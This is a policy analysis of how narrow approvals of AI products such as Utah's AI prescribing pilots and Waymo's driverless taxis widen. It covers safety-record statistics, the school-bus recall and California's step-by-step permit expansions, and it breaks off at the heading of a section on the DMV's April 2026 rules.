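# How narrow approvals of new AI products widen, and whether regulators can set the terms in advance

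## What a narrow approval permits and how its scope grows

A narrow approval lets a firm offer a product only for stated tasks, places, users, volumes or periods. Regulators often choose one for an AI product whose risks nobody can yet measure well. They let a driverless taxi service open in part of one city, or a prescribing program handle a short list of drugs. The firm works within those limits, builds up a record and then asks for broader approval. The regulator's decision then depends largely on how relevant that record is to wider use, and on whether the regulator had settled beforehand what it would accept as proof.

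In October 2025, for example, Utah began letting a company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for some 190 drugs. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford University, described most of those drugs as low-risk but warned of scope creep, in which people agree to one deployment and soon find they have admitted "a much larger presence of AI in healthcare than we originally envisioned". Four months later the state approved its first pilot in which AI writes initial prescriptions, for acne and under physicians' oversight, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) lists it as one of three new pilots that could eventually run without human review. The legal scholar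 Sara Gerke and colleagues had warned that renewals could lead to autonomous initial prescribing, the University of Illinois News Bureau reported. AI's role in Utah's clinics plainly grew, but judging whether this was scope creep requires a closer look at what a permission contains.

### Forms of narrow approval

Narrow approvals take different forms in different fields. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products on real customers under relaxed or adapted rules, for a limited time and under supervision. The United Kingdom launched the first in 2015, for financial technology, and about thirty jurisdictions have since set up sandboxes that deal with AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. A restricted licence lets a new bank open under caps, such as a limit on deposits, which the supervisor lifts when the bank meets set conditions. A driverless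 permit lets a company run vehicles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, normally within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the vehicle to drive itself.

Medicine has older forms of narrow approval. A drug indication is the medical use, for a given disease and group of patients, that a regulator has approved. A further use for a drug already on the market is a supplemental indication. A device clearance is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device, including software, because the maker has shown that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate.

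Utah uses regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that suspend or adapt a named state rule for one AI product for a limited time. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires each agreement to state limits on how the firm may use its product, which may include the number and types of users and the geographic area. Each agreement must also list safeguards, consumer disclosures and reporting duties.

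These instruments differ in whether they expire. A sandbox test or a Utah agreement does, so the firm has to ask for more time. A drug indication or device clearance normally has no end date, so the regulator must act to narrow it.

### The dimensions of scope

A permission's scope includes the task, place, users, volume, degree of human supervision and duration it covers. A product's name is a poor guide to its scope. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for firms deciding which AI trials to expand, gives the example of a refund system. The system may recommend refunds to a clerk who reads each recommendation, pay refunds that a clerk has individually approved, or pay them on its own up to a cap. The business idea is the same in all three cases, but the risk and the evidence it requires are very different.

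Limits on a product's task can be finer than they look. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good test results support using the software for detection, but using it to guide referral or treatment in a clinic needs further evidence. Where software is used also matters. Software that detects pneumonia has performed unevenly across hospitals, partly because a model can exploit cues peculiar to one hospital. Limits can also apply to users, as in Utah's acne pilot, which excludes minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

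Growth in volume can defeat a safeguard, even though it seems the most harmless way for an approval to widen because each extra case resembles the last. Srivastava shows this with invented figures. Suppose 1% of a system's actions are unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the firm will tolerate $300,000 of such losses a year. Staff can check 600 actions a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they look at. At a pilot volume of 300 actions a day, the expected yearly loss with no checking is 300 × 365 × 0.01 × $200, or $219,000, so the pilot would pass even if the checks caught nothing. At 1,644 actions a day, the unchecked loss is about $1.2 million, and the checks must stop 75% of unsafe actions to keep losses within the firm's tolerance. But staff can check only 36% of the day's actions, so they would stop only 31% of the unsafe ones, and the firm would lose roughly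 $828,000 a year. To stay within its tolerance, it would have to check 1,451 actions a day or limit volume to about 920 actions a day.

Human supervision is easy to overlook as a dimension of scope because the product keeps doing the same task for the same people while the checking decreases. Utah's acne pilot starts with two physicians approving every prescription and could end with monthly audits of a tenth of them. Duration is the simplest limit to write down, and it also determines how much time rare or slow harms have to appear.

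### Three routes to a wider scope

Scope can grow through a fresh grant, through inheritance from an earlier product, or through drift in use.

In a fresh grant, the regulator expands the permission itself, for example by adding a district to a taxi permit, a disease to a drug's label, or a lighter stage of review to a prescribing pilot. Someone has to apply and an official has to sign, and outsiders can often find the document afterwards. This makes a fresh grant the easiest kind of growth to examine and put conditions on.

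The FDA authorises nearly all AI medical devices in the United States through its 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows how closely a new device resembles one already authorised, called the predicate. Alshahrani's *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that 1,553 of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026 were 510(k) clearances. A novel device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate can enter through a separate review, De Novo classification, and later devices can then use it as their predicate. Alshahrani counted 40 De Novo grants, 22 of which created product codes under which the FDA went on to issue 181 clearances. That figure is only a rough measure of how many later clearances the novel approvals made possible, because a shared code does not prove that each later maker used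 the original device as its predicate. Earlier research that Alshahrani cites traced many AI devices back, predicate by predicate, to devices with no AI in them.

Precedent can have much the same effect without any legal link between approvals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and does not extend to other firms. It also explains that it began with refills because the task was narrow and the safety question easy to state. About a year later, the office authorised AI to diagnose acne. Mello's remark to Marketplace fits this pattern best, since each permission may stay within its limits while the range of permitted uses grows.

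The use of an approved product can widen without any decision by a regulator. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* points out that clinicians and patients already use many medical technologies outside their intended uses, in arguing that AI is less novel in this respect than it seems. Doctors call it indication creep when a treatment spreads from the patients in whom it worked to broader groups in whom nobody has tested it. Professional societies have sometimes encouraged this. With software, the firm can also change the product after approval. MedPage Today's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026) quotes a commentary in which Mello observed that, once a system is accepted, vendors may be able to push substantial updates with less scrutiny than the first version received.

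### When growth is creep

Scope creep is growth in scope without evidence in proportion to the added risk. Applying this definition means comparing the permission before and after the change on all six dimensions, identifying which harms the change makes possible or more frequent, and checking what evidence about those harms existed on the day of the change. Most of a firm's old record still applies if it doubles both its volume and its reviewers, but if it removes the reviewers, the old record comes from a different arrangement. Mukundan and colleagues point out that when patients in a clinical trial do better because their doctors used an AI diagnosis, the trial has tested the software and the doctors together. The doctors may have supplied missing facts or stopped bad advice, so the benefit, though real, does not establish that the software would do good on its own.

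Srivastava turns this into a strict rule: evidence from closely supervised use never counts towards less supervised use, while evidence from a smaller volume may count if someone states and justifies the assumption that it transfers. On its own, the rule would stop most permissions from widening, since a firm cannot gather evidence of unsupervised use until someone allows it. A firm can get some of this evidence from a shadow run, in which the system makes decisions that nobody carries out and the firm counts the errors. The rest has to come from widening the permission in steps small enough to serve as tests. That is why the evidence required should be proportionate to the risk, rather than complete proof. A step that exposes a few people to a reversible harm can go ahead on less evidence. Utah's office says it follows the same principle, writing that "the evidence we require rises with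 the risk".

An older literature, on data systems that outgrow their original purposes, defines creep differently. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a system's proper activity. On this account, calling a change creep is partly an accusation that what looked like a change of degree is a change of kind and needs debate. The removal of human review fits that description well. But a regulator cannot easily test for imperceptibility, and secrecy is a poor guide to danger anyway. If a widening is judged by the evidence for it, one that a governor announces at a press conference can still be scope creep, and a sound one may go unnoticed.

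### Widening too soon and widening too late

Both errors are possible, and they harm different people. Widening an approval too soon first harms the people who use the product and, with vehicles, anyone who shares the road. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter urging the state to suspend the renewals programme, warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". A renewal without a visit also removes a chance for preventive care, a concern that Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* draws from Mello's commentary. Other firms may be hurt later, because a hasty rollout can damage public trust and feed a backlash against AI generally, as Daniel Aaron, a physician at the University of Utah's law school, argued in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical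 board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

If the regulator widens an approval too late, people who would have been better off with the product go without it in the meantime. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, describes patients who can't see a physician for a renewal because of cost or physical barriers, and expects rural shortages of clinicians to make this worse. The firm also loses revenue, and a small one may run out of money before the regulator decides.

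Sometimes an approval stays narrow because no firm asks to widen it. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, only 4.4% of AI devices on the US market carried a label specifically for patients under 18, and seven sponsors (1.9%) had extended a first indication to children. Doctors' use of adult devices on children is a long-standing problem in this field, so a label that never widens can itself lead to use beyond what was approved.

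Let *p* be the chance that the product is unsafe at the wider scope, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit that people forgo by waiting if it is safe. Widening now has the higher expected value when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. At a 5% chance of being unsafe, that holds as long as the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Evidence changes *p*, while caps and human review lower *H*, so a narrow approval can be worth granting even when *p* is still very uncertain. The harm and the benefit fall on different people, which the formula does not show. People injured by a product usually know it and can complain, but people who went without medicine because they could not get an appointment will seldom trace that to a regulator's caution. The firm, which loses money from the delay, ends up speaking for them.

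### Promises made in advance

Precommitment means binding a later decision so that departing from it is difficult or impossible. For a narrow approval, the regulator would state an expansion criterion in advance, which is a condition the firm must meet before the approval's scope grows. The regulator would promise to widen the approval if the firm meets the criterion and to refuse if it does not. The promise to widen lets a firm justify spending money on evidence, because the regulator cannot keep adding requirements. The promise to refuse protects the public from time inconsistency, in which a rule that was best when announced is no longer best for the rule-maker when it must be applied.

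Utah has committed more firmly to refusing expansion than to granting it. Its office states that missing a benchmark stops a pilot from advancing, rather than just delaying it. But a firm that meets its benchmarks has no enforceable promise of expansion, since it still needs the office's approval to move to the next phase, and the Utah Code lets the office end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The commitment to refuse is also limited, because the state and the firm can agree to change a criterion after signing. Utah and Doctronic have already tightened a criterion this way once. The company used to need 250 prescriptions in total to advance, and now needs 250 in each group of medications. Loosening a criterion would not require patients' consent, because they are not parties to the agreement.

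The scheme's firmest limit is its time limit. The Utah Code allows an initial period of at most 12 months and up to two extensions of 12 months each. The office cannot extend an agreement beyond those three years, regardless of the firm's record.

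## What a safety record from a limited launch can prove

A criterion for widening an approval usually refers to a safety record, and the firm that wants to expand usually produces that record. Driverless taxis are the best case for studying such records, because US operators must report their crashes to the federal government and Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, publishes a detailed comparison of its cars with human drivers.

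### How a firm builds its record

The firm chooses where to launch, within whatever the regulator allows, and that choice can greatly affect how safe its product looks. By Waymo's benchmark figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its cars run, but 1.95 in Phoenix, so an average driver would look more than three times as safe in Phoenix.

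Once the service is running, the firm decides when the cars stay off the road, which software they run and how much help they get from remote staff. In April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits as an interim measure under a recall, according to a notice from the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). That was a sensible precaution, but the crash rate afterwards reflects the restrictions and the remote staff's help as well as the cars.

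The firm also holds the logs, but an NHTSA order requires operators to report even minor crashes, and the agency can investigate if the reports look inconsistent. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so in this respect the comparison with human drivers is, if anything, unfair to the driverless cars. But crash data leave out traffic violations in which the car hits nothing. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records don't count untouched human-driven cars either. This makes the two sets of data match, though they miss any tendency of the driverless cars to make other people collide.

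Next, the firm's analysts choose a comparison group. Waymo uses all human drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. This is the right group for measuring how the service changes safety on existing roads, but it is easier to outperform than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo would also like to compare itself with human taxi and ride-hail drivers, but says no public data cover them across enough types of crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), however, cites a 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco.

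No rule requires Waymo to publish its comparison with human drivers, and a firm with a worse record could withhold its own. Waymo does publish the comparison, along with its mileage and crash lists, so anyone can check its calculations.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a firm reports that some harm has never happened in *n* trials, which may be miles, rides or prescriptions. If the trials are independent and the true chance of the harm in each is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher *p* would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

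Utah requires a review of 250 cases for each group of drugs. A review that finds no errors is still consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2% (3/250). This limit assumes that the error rate stayed the same throughout and that somebody would have noticed any error. One error raises the limit to about 1.9% (4.7/250), and two raise it to about 2.5% (6.3/250).

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US road death rate at 1.02 per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. A fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death, or about 465 million with one, before the upper bound on its death rate fell to that level. The benchmark is uncertain, because the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months, which would lower the 294 million miles to 268 million.

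Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the distance. Doing so without a death would show only that the cars were probably no deadlier than human drivers. It would take 11 billion miles to show that they were 20% less deadly, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it was real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that firms could not prove safety by test-driving before launch. They recommended pilots, and rules designed from the outset to change as evidence came in.

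Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 294 million miles in under a year and a half, but 11 billion would still take about half a century. The miles required also depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. In RAND's formula, they are proportional to (1 − *A*)/*A*², where *A* is the fraction by which the cars cut the human rate. Proving an 80% cut therefore takes about 1/64 of the miles needed to prove a 20% cut. The formula is crude when events are very few, but it explains why comparisons of injuries, which are far more common than deaths, can become informative after millions of miles.

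### Evidence by subgroup

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles, 98% on city streets and 2% on freeways, without a certain kind of crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound on its overall rate of 3/10, or 0.3 crashes per million miles. But the fleet drove only 200,000 miles on freeways, so the bound there is 3/0.2, or 15 crashes per million miles, which is fifty times as high. The freeway bound is the relevant one if the firm wants permission for more freeway driving.

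The looser bound is warranted because the fleet could have a high freeway crash rate and still have had no freeway crashes so far. If the true rate were 5 crashes per million miles, the fleet would average one crash in 200,000 freeway miles and have a 37% chance of having none. Lowering the freeway bound to 0.3 per million miles would require 10 million freeway miles without a crash. A rule that requires a certain number of miles before the next permit, as California's does, therefore provides little evidence about safety in conditions that account for few of those miles.

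The same arithmetic applies to driving in rain or at night and, in medicine, to patients taking a drug that few others in the pilot take. A regulator cannot ask for a tight bound on every subgroup, because each division leaves fewer trials in each part. It has to choose the subgroups where the harm could plausibly have a different cause.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo's newest comparison of its cars with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Regardless of who was at fault, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark, 82% fewer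 in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
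| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and 3 serious crashes where it predicts 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious crashes. Among airbag crashes, however, Waymo found no statistically significant reduction in head-on or secondary crashes.

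The benchmark creates more doubt than chance does. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. That is still large, and the reduction in airbag crashes is 82% without any such correction.

The results for single cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its crash rate is 0.35 per million miles. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record on its own is compatible with no improvement. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious crash give an upper bound of 0.045, against a human rate of 0.15, which is convincing evidence of improvement.

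The reduction in injury crashes was also 82% in the updates through December 2025 and March 2026, even as the service grew. But each update includes all the earlier miles, so a recent rise in the crash rate would barely change the figure. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled between March and June 2026, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in a peer-reviewed journal. In September 2026 it called the data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Waymo estimated that number by subtracting actual crashes from expected crashes and assuming at least one injured person per crash, so it depends on the benchmark used for expected crashes.

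The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, reached similar results from liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers generally, and bodily injury claims 92% lower. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, which largely answers the objection that Waymo's advantage comes from its modern vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless operation, across all the firms that report to NHTSA, with the mix among human drivers. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's. But the method doesn't use mileage, so it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, and it relies on the same reports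 from the firms.

Altogether, this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the city streets where the cars have driven most. It doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison, or deaths, which the firm does not yet report separately for the same reason.

### The school-bus failures

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one. Video of the incident reached the press, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt. CBT News reported that NHTSA thought similar incidents were likely because Waymo was expanding so fast.

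Austin's school district told NHTSA of 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses. Five came after Waymo had written to reassure the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop running cars while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. It had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

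Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it said that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the affected software to a release of 20 August 2025. Growth in the service may therefore be only part of the explanation, since the cars were running new software as well as meeting more school buses.

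*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's count of violations had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined one from 12 January. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly. The car then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, though nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are a poor standard here too.

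In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have helped. The period after it was long, the fleet was driving more miles and people were watching for violations, all of which would raise the count.

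*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but this risk should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, not per mile driven. Applying the rule of three therefore requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in that time, and schools were closed for much of the summer. If the cars met 3,000 and passed none illegally, the upper bound would be one violation in 1,000 encounters.

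Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so crash statistics could not have revealed these violations. Education Week (2026) reported that the evidence in Austin came from cameras on the buses, which Waymo did not control. A city without such cameras might have had the same violations and recorded none of them.

### When evidence carries over to a new setting

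A firm asks to expand before it has a record in the new setting, so the regulator has to judge how far the old record applies there. It applies best where the causes of failure are the same. A car that reliably detects pedestrians in Phoenix uses the same sensors and software to detect them in Houston. But failures that look alike can have different causes. Waymo's recall dealt with software that made cars set off too early, whereas on 12 January the software had stopped the car and a person gave it the wrong answer. Testing the new software alone, however long, would not have revealed the risk of human error.

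The old record must also cover the conditions in the new place. If a firm knows its crash rate in each kind of driving, it can predict its rate in a new city by weighting each rate by that kind of driving's share of the miles there. Suppose it has 1 crash per million miles in dry weather and 3 in rain. In a city where a tenth of the driving is in rain, it should expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 crashes per million miles. The firm can't make this calculation for conditions missing from the old record. For instance, none of the five cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, but Denver does, and Waymo announced in July 2026 that it was preparing driverless operations there.

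Finally, the system has to stay the same for its past record to count, and it seldom does. Waymo's comparison pools every software version since the start, and the firm is now adapting its newest driving system to a different model of car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher agrees with Phil Koopman, a specialist in the field, that assuming nothing has changed is normally wrong. The researcher still finds the assumption useful as a test, because a firm's claim is too strong if its miles would not support it even when all of them count.

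The same researcher criticises RAND's approach for treating a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before launch, so it is better to ask how much the miles add to the confidence that people already had. In the earlier example, the fleet drove 9.8 million miles in cities and 200,000 on freeways without a crash. Suppose its crash rate in each setting is either 0.1 per million miles, which would be acceptable, or 1 per million, which would not, and that engineering tests had made the regulator 80% confident of the lower rate in each. The city miles make it almost certain that the cars are acceptable in cities. The freeway miles, taken alone, raise confidence about freeways only from 80% to 83%.

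If failures had the same causes in the city and on freeways, the city record would also settle whether freeway driving is safe. If the regulator sees an even chance of this, its confidence about freeways rises to just over 90%. Most of that increase comes from the argument that the causes are shared, which the firm has to support with engineering evidence. Another million clean miles in the city would add almost nothing.

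## How driverless taxi permits widened step by step

Two state agencies regulate driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. A company that wants more territory applies first to the DMV and then to the CPUC, and the two agencies apply different tests.

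### The sequence of permits

The DMV has allowed testing with a human driver since 2014. In 2018 it added rules for testing without one and for deployment, which means running the cars outside a testing programme. Under those rules, a firm largely certified its own readiness, for example by stating that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied they were safe (PropertyCasualty360, *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2018). The order of the permits has not changed since, but in April 2026 the DMV added minimum test mileages and required a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk.

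California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the current requirements for testing. To test with a driver, a firm must file a description of its safety case, details of each car and its software version, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. It must already have tested the cars in controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it plans to use them. To test without a driver, the firm must first drive 50,000 miles with a driver, covering the full range of roads and conditions in which the cars are meant to drive themselves. It must also report the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures, and send local authorities a notice listing the roads, hours and number of cars. Both testing permits last two years, and neither allows the firm to charge passengers.

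For driverless deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of testing, this time with nobody at the wheel. The firm must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The DMV must give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application, but the rules contain no procedure for outsiders to protest. A firm whose application fails can demand a hearing. A deployment permit has no end date.

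The CPUC has two stages of its own. In the first, the pilot programmes, companies may not charge fares or offer shared rides, and those running driverless cars must file quarterly reports and a passenger safety plan. In the second, a company may charge for driverless rides, but it needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a fuller passenger safety plan. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what the plan must cover, including how passengers find the right car, how they reach staff during a ride, and what the company does about hostile people in or around the vehicle.

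A company makes this request in a filing called an advice letter. The commissioners vote on the first letter. After that, the company has to file again only if a change would "materially affect the approaches" in its safety plan, and staff can approve the new letter. Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on six grounds, such as a material error in the filing or a conflict with the law. No one can protest on policy grounds if the request follows rules the CPUC has already made.

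This is a form of precommitment, because the CPUC decided in November 2020 what a company must show. Its staff now check filings against that list, so a company can predict the outcome fairly well. But the CPUC wrote the list before any company ran a paid driverless service in California. Staff use it to check whether the plan covers each topic, and it includes no measure of how safely passengers have travelled under the previous plan.

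### The vote of August 2023

Waymo received California's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel in October 2018, for a few towns around its headquarters in Mountain View. In November 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let it offer the public free driverless rides. Waymo applied the next month to charge for them in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The commissioners approved the request on 10 August 2023 by three votes to one. At the same meeting they approved wider service for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October.

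San Francisco's transport and planning agencies had opposed the approvals. Driverless cars had been stopping in traffic and getting in the way of buses and firefighters, usually without hitting anything, so crash statistics missed most of the problem. Within a week of the vote the agencies asked the CPUC to put both approvals on hold, and on 11 September they applied for a rehearing. In the application on Waymo, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and the other two agencies complained that the company could now run a commercial service with "no limitations on geographic area, service hours, or fleet size". Waymo also did not have to report how often its cars obstructed the streets. The agencies also argued that an advice letter was too informal a procedure for such a decision.

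The city's first point was, in effect, that the CPUC had not granted a narrow approval. Waymo went from free rides to paid service at all hours across the whole city, with no cap on its fleet, so the CPUC had no occasion to review its record before the fleet grew. In the CPUC's defense, Waymo had met every condition set for it, and adding more at the end would have broken the promise that gives companies a reason to meet such conditions. The CPUC's mistake came earlier, when it set conditions that did not cover obstructing traffic. In November 2023 the CPUC changed the wording of its resolution but left Waymo's permission in place.

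### Waymo's later extensions

The CPUC has since granted Waymo three more approvals, each after the DMV had expanded Waymo's operational design domain. The dates come from the CPUC's 2026 letter.

| Area added for paid driverless rides | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Decided by | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before filing | 12 Dec 2022 | 10 Aug 2023 | Commissioners | 241 |
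| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 Jan 2024 | 19 Jan 2024 | 1 Mar 2024 | Staff | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 Mar 2025 | 26 Mar 2025 | 19 May 2025 | Staff | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 Nov 2025 | 28 Jan 2026 | 14 Aug 2026 | Staff | 198 |

Waymo needed the CPUC's authorisation for all four extensions before it could charge for driverless rides in the new areas, but only the first required a full application and a vote by the commissioners. For the others, Waymo amended its DMV permit and filed a revised passenger safety plan, which CPUC staff could approve. The latest extension reaches Sacramento and San Diego and also covers a new vehicle, the Ojai.

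Local governments opposed Waymo's move into Los Angeles. CPUC (2024) records protests from the Los Angeles Department of Transportation, San Mateo County, the City of South San Francisco, San Francisco's county transportation authority and a taxi workers' group, along with 81 letters of support. Staff approved the extension anyway. Several protesters asked the commissioners to review the decision, but the approval stayed in force during the review, so Waymo did not have to wait for the outcome. The commissioners upheld the approval in June 2024. Nobody protested against the San José extension, according to CPUC (2025).

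In 2026 the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the area's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its routes, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade and that cities should have a say in whether driverless services come to them. CPUC staff rejected these objections as outside the scope of the filing. They said that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road, and that competition and local control belonged in an industry-wide rulemaking.

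Each of those answers is reasonable alone, but together they leave a local body with nowhere to contest a particular extension. The DMV has no protest procedure, and a general rulemaking will not decide whether Waymo is ready for San Diego. Waymo replied to the protest that the CPUC had already considered and refused a veto for cities, because a company would then face a patchwork of local rules.

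The protest may still have had some effect. In May 2026 staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and how it stops children from travelling alone. They approved the plan after finding that Waymo's answers responded to the request. This extra review partly explains why the fourth decision took almost five times as long as the second.

Waymo's service also grew in ways that needed no new state approval. The 2023 permission already allowed operation at all hours. The domain that California approved in early 2024 included freeways at up to 65 miles per hour, but Waymo waited about 20 months, until November 2025, to open freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. This caution was to its credit, but the launch date depended on Waymo's judgement of its own readiness, and no regulator had to look at the evidence again.

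Airports are different because their owners control access. San José's airport opened to Waymo at the same time as the freeways. San Francisco owns its airport, so it could impose the gradual expansion there that its earlier objections had failed to secure. The permit it issued in September 2025 first allowed cars with a specialist at the wheel, then driverless cars carrying employees, and then driverless cars carrying the public. Public rides began in January 2026.

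### The DMV rules of April 2026

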